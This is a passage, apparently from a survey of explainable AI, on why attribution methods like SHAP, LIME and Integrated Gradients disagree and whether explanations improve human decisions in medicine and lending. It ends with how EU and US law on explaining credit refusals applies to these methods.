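| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

So the same two explanations can seem to agree completely or hardly at all, depending on the measure.

### How much the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They used large samples, so random variation between runs explains little of their findings.

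For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, so even two random lists would share 71% of their entries on average. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German loan applications, which had 20 features and therefore many more possible rankings.

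On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. That is very low, though random rankings of the words in a typical article, which has about 44, would score only 0.02. On photos, agreement depended on which parts of the image the methods scored. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same image patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

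The researchers then showed 25 people, about half of them from the first group, pairs of explanations selected because they conflicted. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7%. In about a third of cases they preferred a method for its theory or its publication date, and in another third they picked the explanation that better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide here because someone who expects prior offences to matter will tend to reject an explanation that reveals a model's reliance on race.

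Fourteen participants said they had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to choose between them, five had no clear way to resolve the conflict, and only two measured which explanation fitted the model better.

### Unreliable methods or different quantities

Krishna and colleagues warn that practitioners may be making important decisions with misleading explanations. A lender that runs only one method won't learn that another would have reversed the sign of a bankruptcy's contribution. Running several would reveal the disagreement, but it would also let the lender send the customer whichever explanation is most convenient. Counterfactuals have the same problem, and *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) found very high disagreement between the methods that generate them.

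In a more forgiving account, Sarpong and Commey argue that most pairs of attribution methods compute different quantities, so it would be strange if their results agreed. They trace the differences to five choices.

| Choice | What it settles | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the model outputs when a feature is absent | SHAP |
| Reference | Which input to compare the case with | Integrated Gradients, some versions of SHAP |
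| Path | The route from the reference to the case | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies to test | LIME, occlusion, RISE |
| Conservation rule | What quantity to pass back through the network | LRP |

Their example is a model that multiplies two features, $f = x_1x_2$. If $x_1$ stands for income and $x_2$ for a clean record, an applicant who has both scores 1 and anyone who lacks either scores 0. Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2 when it compares the applicant who has both with a reference applicant who has neither.

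A different reference can change these scores, as it changed Ana's Shapley values, and so can a different path. Integrated Gradients takes a straight line, but a method could follow any path $\gamma$ from the reference to the case and give feature $i$ the score

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(\alpha)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

Suppose the path starts with both inputs at 0 and raises income first. The gradient for income is $x_2$, which is still 0, so income gets none of the score. The record then rises with income already at 1, so it gets the whole score. Raising the record first reverses the result. The scores add up to 1 on every path, so checking the total would not reveal which path was used.

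The measurements by Krishna and colleagues partly support this account. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs agreed much less. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the second also takes account of the feature's value.

Even if answers differ only because the methods use different definitions, none of them is necessarily dependable. A lender that accepted its software's default reference may be unable to say why Ana's explanation should use it. Sarpong and Commey go a little too far when they say that disagreement under different choices reflects the choices and not the model. For a linear model, every path between the same two points gives the same scores. If two paths give different scores, the model must be curved or combine features, so the disagreement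 partly reflects the model.

### Investigating a conflict

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for a team whose methods disagree:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or pixels.
2. Compare their value functions and references.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a real disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

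Even the first step can resolve a conflict. With the points version of the loan model (2 for an income, 1 each for a clean record and a home), one analyst might explain Ana's points and another the decision. If all eight types of applicant are equally likely, the Shapley values are:

| Output explained | Income | Record | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | −1 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Decision | −5/12 | +1/12 | −1/24 |

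In the first row, her lack of a home counts half as much as her lack of an income, and in the second it counts a tenth as much. Both rows are correct, but only the second explains the refusal itself.

The protocol leaves out the path and the conservation rule, which a team should also compare. Once all five choices match, the methods' answers may differ little. For example, if KernelSHAP used every coalition and still differed from the exact Shapley values, the difference would suggest a software error. Sarpong and Commey also want studies to routinely report these choices, along with sample sizes, random seeds and the results of faithfulness tests.

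### Splitting the data into regions

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) try to remove disagreement as well as diagnose it. They consider methods that measure a feature's effect by removing features, and trace conflicts between these methods to interactions, where one feature's effect depends on another, and to correlated features.

Their example is the model

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4.$$

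$X_2$ and $X_3$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, $X_1$ averages zero, and $X_4$ tends to be close to $X_3$. For an input where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1, the score for $X_1$ depends on how much of the interaction a method counts.

| How the method measures $X_1$ | All cases | Only cases with $X_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add it before any other feature | 0 | 3 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley) | 1.5 | 3 |
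| Add it after all the others | 3 | 3 |

$X_1$ seems to do nothing when it is added first, because its positive effect when $X_2$ is 1 cancels its negative effect when $X_2$ is −1. Among cases with $X_2 = 1$, the product is $3X_1$ and the methods agree.

The methods disagree about $X_4$ because it is correlated with $X_3$. If $X_4$ is 1 and a method adds it first, interventional averaging gives it a score of 2. Conditional averaging gives about 2.76, because a high $X_4$ also makes a high $X_3$ likely. Among cases with $X_3 = 1$, $X_4$ adds no information about $X_3$, so the two scores match.

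GRANITE searches for such regions much as a program grows a decision tree. It looks for splits that minimise

$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k}\Bigl[\sum_i \ell\bigl(\phi_1(i) - \phi_2(i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\Omega_k$ is a region, $\phi_1(i)$ and $\phi_2(i)$ are the two methods' scores for feature $i$, and $\ell$ is a penalty such as the squared difference.

The drawback is that part of the explanation moves into the definition of the regions. If we split the loan applicants by income, the model refuses everyone in Ana's region, so every method gives her three scores of zero. The methods agree, but a letter with only those scores would not mention that she has no income. To remove the remaining interaction, we would have to split the applicants who have an income by their payment record. The regions would then make up most of a decision tree for the whole model. A real model might need far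 too many regions for anyone to read. Herbinger and colleagues accept that the number has to stay small, which may leave some disagreement.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead changes the model by adding agreement between explanation methods to its training objective. Developers can then choose how much disagreement to allow. Training for agreement could help if it leads to a simpler model, but two methods can also agree on a wrong explanation.

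### Equivalent models and different reasons

A lender that keeps the same explanation method can still get different reasons if it switches models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) used 24 datasets to make 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of them, the models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. In one example, two models rated the same defendant as high-risk, but the largest share of the attribution went to prior convictions in XGBoost (38%) and to age in logistic regression (42%).

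The disagreement was much greater between different types of model, such as trees and linear models, than within one type. Suppose an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience. A tree-based model can learn the combination, so a person's SHAP score for education will depend on her experience. A linear model has to approximate the pattern with a fixed weight for each feature, and may put some weight on other features that correlate with these two. Thackshanaramana argues that more data won't close the gap if the true pattern contains an interaction.

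However, the study counted two models as making the same predictions if their yes/no answers matched, even if one put a defendant's risk at 51% and the other at 99%. Models can also differ on inputs that the data do not contain. SHAP scores depend only on a model's outputs and the reference data, so two models with identical outputs for every possible input would have identical scores if the reference data were the same.

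Each of the conflicting rankings may correctly describe its own model, so the conflict doesn't show that SHAP failed. But a lender that chooses between equally accurate models is also choosing which reasons its customers will get, often without realising it. Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score to identify predictions whose explanations are likely to stay the same across model types.

### Grouping ages

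The way a developer prepares the data can also affect an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. Patel then grouped people's ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, without retraining the model. With three bins of equal width, the model received an age of about 29 for everyone under 41.

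Patel explained the predictions for 120 people and compared the change in the score for age with the change from just rerunning the method with new random samples. KernelSHAP's score moved by more than this random variation in all six set-ups, while LIME's did so in only two. But LIME's scores were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs, which makes a real change harder to detect, so this result doesn't make LIME the more dependable method.

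Binning the ages changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. Depending on the bins, 45% to 94% had a large change in their SHAP score for age while their predicted class stayed the same. Patel shows that KernelSHAP is still working correctly, because binning the ages is mathematically equivalent to explaining the original model for a person of a different age, with the ages in the reference data binned too.

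The feature rankings barely changed, with a median correlation above 0.979 in every set-up, and the top three features typically stayed the same. A letter listing the main reasons would therefore usually stay the same, but a chart showing exact scores might change. Patel also cites a warning by Hwang and colleagues that someone could use choices like these to make a discriminatory model look neutral.

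### Choosing a method by weighted criteria

Krishna and colleagues suggest first deciding what an explanation should achieve, then choosing the method that best achieves it. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) offers a formal procedure, which filters out methods that do not meet the user's requirements and then scores the rest on several criteria. Users can set the criteria's weights directly, derive them by comparing the criteria in pairs, or have a formula calculate them from the scores.

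Ten decision techniques then rank the methods. The simplest multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. A Borda count combines the ten rankings by giving a method more points the higher it places in each.

Suppose one method scores 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for faithfulness, and another scores 0.3 and 0.8. A website operator who puts 70% of the weight on speed and the rest on faithfulness would choose the first, by 0.78 to 0.45. An auditor who puts 80% on faithfulness would choose the second, by 0.70 to 0.58.

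In the paper's tests, LIME ranked first in the first use case and TreeSHAP in the second. LIME stayed first in 98.5% of the sensitivity tests for its use case, and TreeSHAP in 94.3% of the tests for its own. The top-ranked method can change with the task because different methods pass the filter, their scores change, and users have different priorities. For example, TreeSHAP passes the filter only if the model consists of trees.

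The agreement among the ten techniques is less reassuring than it seems, because they all start from the same scores and weights, so a misleading measure of faithfulness would affect every ranking. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are many such measures, which leaves users unsure how to proceed.

A weighted total can also hide a mismatch between the method and the question. An attribution method could score best on speed, stability and faithfulness and still not show Ana whether a given income would be enough. eXplego, an earlier selection tool that the paper describes, partly avoids this problem by starting with the user's needs. The user answers two to five questions, such as what type of explanation they want, and eXplego recommends one of 13 methods for tabular data.

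## Whether explanations help the people who read them

A tool like eXplego can match an explanation to a user's question, but researchers have to test people to find out if they do any better with it. Suppose a lender shows its loan officers the model's recommendation with an explanation. Researchers could measure four outcomes:

- Liking: the officers rate the explanation as clear, useful or trustworthy.
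- Predicting the model: they say what it will decide about a new applicant. (The prediction tests of language models' explanations did this, mostly with other models as the readers.)
- Appropriate reliance: they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and ignoring right advice is under-reliance.
- Better decisions: more of their own decisions turn out to be correct.

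An explanation can improve decisions while making over-reliance worse. Suppose the model gives correct advice on 80 of every 100 applicants, and officers either follow that advice or do the opposite.

| What officers see | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 78 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 82 |
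| With an explanation that exposes mistakes | 74 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation helps only because the model is usually right. If the model were right half the time and the officers kept the same habits, adding that explanation would cut their correct decisions from about 69 to 59.

### Experiments from 2018 to 2021

In their 2018 paper on Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's output. They recruited 26 students with some training in machine learning and showed them a few of the model's predictions with anchors, LIME's weights or no explanation. The students then guessed the output for new cases or answered "I don't know". On two tasks in which the model answered questions about pictures, guesses made with anchors were right 93% and 99% of the time, compared with 58% and 76% for LIME. Students also guessed in far fewer cases with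 anchors, because they could see when a rule didn't apply.

People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used two or eight features. Only some of them saw the model's weights. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at predicting its output, but they were no better at following the model when that would have helped them. People who saw the weights were also worse at correcting a large mistake the model made in pricing a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers overloaded them.

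In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), 1,626 participants judged beer or book reviews, or answered law school admission questions, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Many earlier studies had used a system much more accurate than its users, so anything that made people defer to it would have looked helpful. In this study, the system's advice improved decisions, but adding explanations to its stated confidence did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

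Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people did better with an explained prediction than on their own, but no better than with the prediction alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, and explanations made no significant difference. The evidence on trust is more positive. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies.

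### Skin photographs

Some of the largest recent experiments are in medicine. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether each of 12 photos showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a skin cancer. An image model gave a prediction for every photo and was correct on ten. Depending on their group, people saw the prediction alone or with a Grad-CAM heat map, similar photos with the same label, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to their accuracy.

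| Shown with the prediction | Model right | Model wrong | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the model was right also did the most damage when it was wrong, as we would expect if they mainly made people defer. The overall ranking therefore depends on the model's accuracy. If the effects in the table stayed the same, written explanations would beat the bare prediction only while the model was right more than about 58% of the time. (The differences in the last column were not statistically significant, but the extra harm from wrong written explanations was.)

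GPT-4V was explaining another model's prediction, so its explanations could be plausible without being faithful to how that model worked. When the image model misclassified an unusual mole as melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A reader without medical training was unlikely to recognise this as a weak argument, and people tended to trust the written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them poor.

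Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photo. Without help, the physicians were right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but the gap of about eight points was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 21 points worse with the explanation than with the prediction alone to 4 points better.

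The physicians' accuracy hardly fell when the model was wrong. Xu and colleagues credit their expertise, but this is partly because the physicians were right only about one time in nine, which left little room for their accuracy to fall. Medical students who did the same task relied on the model more, which is better evidence that expertise matters. Written explanations also made the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two, compared with 0.08 when they had no help.

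Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, while others saw the model's first. Final accuracy was about the same, but among physicians with written explanations, seeing the model's answer first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the model was right. Xu and colleagues recommend letting clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's advice.

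### Annotated brain scans

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) describes a trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which doctors were too reluctant to follow AI advice. Fifty radiologists and 75 less expert readers looked for bleeding in 50 head scans under three conditions: with no AI help, with only a prediction, and with a prediction and marks on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), an abstract that appears to describe the same trial, adds that each reader saw every scan in three separate sessions.

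Readers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, and Gaube and colleagues found that the annotations reduced this under-reliance. With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who was right 80% of the time without AI would be right about 88% of the time with this advice.

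That figure compares annotated advice with no advice, so it combines the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction. It also leaves out the cases in which the advice was wrong. The abstract's finding about under-reliance is more relevant, but the abstract gives no effect size for it. Readers were about 1.8 seconds faster per scan with the marks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

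### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested the format of written explanations. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, now an old model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan.

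| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The step-by-step group beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list of five, because radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who got a short answer.

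Some of the benefit probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong, the explanations had no significant effect. But that analysis used fewer cases, and step-by-step reasoning still did better in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. Radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

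### Ten clinicians and a prototype network

The averages in these studies can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The clinicians worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The model was a prototype network, so its explanations pointed to similar parts of training images.

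The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation as well. The estimate had an effect of 1.47 standard deviations, and the explanation added 0.26, which was not significant. Ten people are too few to rule out a useful benefit from the explanation. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

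To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how far each clinician moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Clinicians who saw only the model's estimate moved, on average, 65% of the way from their first estimate towards it, a weight of 0.65. For example, a clinician who first said 200 days and then saw a model estimate of 220 would settle on 213. Adding explanations raised the average weight to 0.71, again not a significant change. Trust did not rise, and the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied the model, whose average error was 9.4 days.

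One clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% once the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. People who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit.

### What doctors and patients prefer

Preference studies are easier to run than tests of diagnosis. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025), for example, surveyed 32 clinicians about LIME, highlighted passages, similar patients and reasons written by a language model. According to a news report from November 2026, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with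 counterfactuals. Patients may well want to know what would have led to a different result, as Ana does about her loan. But satisfaction does not show that either group understood the diagnosis better.

Explanations may not be doctors' main reason to trust a system. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026), in *Towards HCXAI*, surveyed 41 health professionals and interviewed six. Clinical validation and freedom from bias mattered more to them than explainability, but they still wanted explanations to support their own judgement. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, however, dermatologists trusted a system more and were more confident in their diagnoses when it gave reasons in words and marked regions of the image.

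### Raising trust or helping with a task

One interpretation of these results is that explanations mainly make people trust a system. This fits the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and the lay people's results on skin photos, where explanations made people more likely to accept both good and bad advice. It fits the ultrasound study less well, because trust and reliance barely changed there.

Another view is that explanations help when they suit the task. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a brain scan and judge whether it is blood. A student who reads an anchor can check whether a new case meets its conditions. Someone without medical training who reads about an "irregular border" has no good way to check that reason.

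Researchers could blame any failure on a poor match after the fact, so to test this view they need to predict which explanations will work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested such a prediction in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of doing so. In experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with AI help, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check.

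The same idea may explain why heat maps do little to protect doctors from a bad model. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore it. A heat map shows which areas of the lungs the model used, but the doctor still has to read the X-ray to judge whether the prediction is right.

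Checking also takes time and attention, even for trained readers. Bihorac describes a trial in Lahore by Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a test result the physicians had never received. Physicians with access to flawed advice in three of the six cases averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was always accurate.

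The second view seems to explain more of the evidence, including much of what the first gets right. When people can't check an explanation, it mainly makes the advice more or less convincing. But the medical studies did not vary how easy their explanations were to check, so this account of the differences between the studies is plausible but untested.

### Language models in place of human raters

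Many developers never test their explanations on people. In *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics*, Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues (2025) found that only 44% of 43 selected papers (about 19) proposed any human-centred validation, and proposing a test is easier than carrying one out. They chose the 43 as especially relevant from 86 suitable articles, so the percentage may not hold for the whole field.

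Language models could rate explanations far more cheaply than people can. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, September 2026) used GPT-5.4 to play a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user and score explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities. The 17,252 sets of ratings covered SHAP, LIME, DiCE, permutation importance (how much accuracy drops when a feature's values are shuffled) and partial dependence plots (how the average prediction changes with a feature).

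No method scored highest on every measure. SHAP ranked first for faithfulness, transparency and giving enough information for the task; DiCE for clarity and helping people act; and permutation importance for simplicity, overall interpretability and helping people trust the model by the right amount. Across all methods, GPT-5.4's average rating was 5.70 for clarity but only 2.89 for usefulness for action.

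To check these ratings, the researchers recruited 48 people online, who rated SHAP and DiCE explanations of one case about a customer leaving a phone company. They compared people's average ratings with GPT-5.4's across 32 pairs, covering four text explanations and eight qualities. The rank correlation was 0.693. A correlation this high could arise if people and GPT-5.4 agreed only that explanations are generally clearer than they are useful, and not on which explanation is better.

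A user choosing between methods needs people and GPT-5.4 to agree on how the explanations rank on each quality, and that agreement varied widely. They put the four explanations in the same order for simplicity and transparency, but in almost opposite orders for usefulness in taking action (a correlation of −0.894). Four explanations are too few to establish either result.

GPT-5.4's ratings of faithfulness are even harder to interpret because the prompt named the explanation method and the type of model, so a high score for SHAP could partly reflect its reputation. For SHAP and LIME, the faithfulness ratings barely correlated with the results of a deletion test (−0.127) but correlated strongly with stability (up to 0.749). The researchers warn that SHAP's generally higher scores on both stability and rated faithfulness may account for some of the correlation with stability. They recommend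 using language models to screen large numbers of explanations, then testing the important cases with people. Those tests would still need to measure decisions, since the study's 48 participants, like GPT-5.4, only gave ratings.

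## Which explanations meet the legal duty to explain a decision

Both EU and US law require a lender that refuses Ana to give her reasons, whether or not those reasons help anyone make better decisions. EU law is meant to let her dispute the refusal, while US law requires a short list of the main reasons for it, so an explanation can satisfy one and fall short of the other.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

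The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in important decisions a computer makes about them on its own. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that it is. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK that it had given some of her socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

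The court ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, so that she can understand which data it used and contest the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and the agency must give an explanation even if its system is complicated. If the agency thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much CK can see.

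The court also said that the Austrian court handling the case "could" find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. Telling Ana that the lender would have approved her if she had a steady income would fit the court's description.

However, the court did not ask for the smallest change, or for one that the person could make. "We would have approved you if you were ten years younger" would also fit the court's wording, and might help someone who suspected age discrimination. A table of results for several changes would fit too, and the lender would not have to choose a single counterfactual. By saying "could", the court also left the choice to national courts.

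The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, but a lender can't avoid it just by buying credit scores from someone else. The CJEU held in an earlier ruling, discussed in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies through national laws from 20 November 2026, has a lower threshold. If a credit assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision.

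Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This covers credit scoring systems, even if a person makes the final decision. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's duties. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the main rules on systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone it, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provision that classifies credit scoring as high-risk was also postponed, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until December 2027.

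Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that the consumer credit directive applies instead of Article 86 for credit scoring. But the directive excludes mortgages, so Article 86 could still matter to someone refused a home loan.

### Specific reasons in US law

The US duty is older and applies whether a person or a model makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the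 applicant. The lender need not say how a factor counted against her or what would have changed the outcome.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a points system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who just passed, or below the average for all applicants. In the points version of the loan model (2 for an income, 1 each for a clean record and a home, 3 to pass), Ana's shortfalls are as follows if all eight types of applicant are equally common:

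| Compared with | Income | Record | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with exactly 3 points | 2 | none | 1/2 |
| All applicants | 1 | none | 1/2 |

Income comes first either way. The second row matches the negative Shapley values for her points, so SHAP with this reference is close to a method the commentary already accepts. But home comes second, so a letter giving two reasons could mislead her. An opaque model has no separate points for each factor, so its owner also has to show that an attribution method finds the real principal reasons. This is hard to show for LIME if a new set of random samples can change the top feature.

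### What each method would tell Ana

Neither the CJEU's judgment nor Regulation B requires a particular explanation method. The problems below therefore depend on one interpretation of the rules, and a court might disagree with it.

| What the lender sends Ana | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| SHAP scores of −5/12, +1/12 and −1/24 | Most people could not interpret them, and the last one is misleading |
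| LRP scores from the loan network | They are all zero, so they give no reason |
| "With a steady income, we would have approved you" | She can't tell that the model also used her record and home ownership |
| "No steady income, so refuse" | It has the same gap, and a rule from Anchors may have exceptions |
| The four-line rule list | None here, but a list of 200 lines would not be concise |
| "You do not own a home", from a language model | It is false |

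A global ranking of features looks inadequate in the EU because the CJEU requires an explanation of the person's own result. According to Górski, courts in Amsterdam and Austria had earlier accepted average weights across all cases.

A better letter to Ana would read: "We refused your application because you have no steady income. We also considered your payment record, which is clean, and that you do not own a home. We would have approved you if you had a steady income and the same payment record. A home alone would not have changed our decision." The lender could write this letter even if its model is opaque, by listing the model's inputs and resubmitting her application with one answer changed at a time.

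### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues published scores for how well ten model-agnostic methods suit the AI Act's requirements. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each provision demands. The researchers then combined these demands with their ratings of each method from 1 to 5. For Article 86, the total is

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{p+n}{2} + \frac{s + 0.5\,a}{1.5} + c\right),$$

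where each letter is a rating divided by 5. The letters stand for leaving out irrelevant features ($p$), including relevant ones ($n$), stability ($s$), resistance to manipulation ($a$) and brevity ($c$). Resistance to manipulation has half weight because they judged that Article 86 only partly requires it.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
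| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| CEM (finds minimal features whose presence or absence matters) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The scores in the rows for DiCE, CEM and LIME come from applying the formula to the published ratings. LIME came last of the nine methods that can explain a single decision. SHAP also came first for the information that developers must give to organisations using their systems (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76).

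ChatGPT 4o produced the first estimates of the ratings. The researchers then reviewed them against the literature and changed every one, but the chatbot's figures may still have influenced the final ratings. SHAP's perfect faithfulness score is a bigger concern. It implies that SHAP credits only features that matter, yet SHAP gives Ana's lack of a home a negative score. If SHAP got 3 instead of 5 for both faithfulness ratings, its total would fall to 0.67, just below Anchors. Changing the legal weights did not affect the rankings, but the researchers did not test changes to the ratings. Sovrano also developed RuleSHAP, one of the methods near the top of the ranking.

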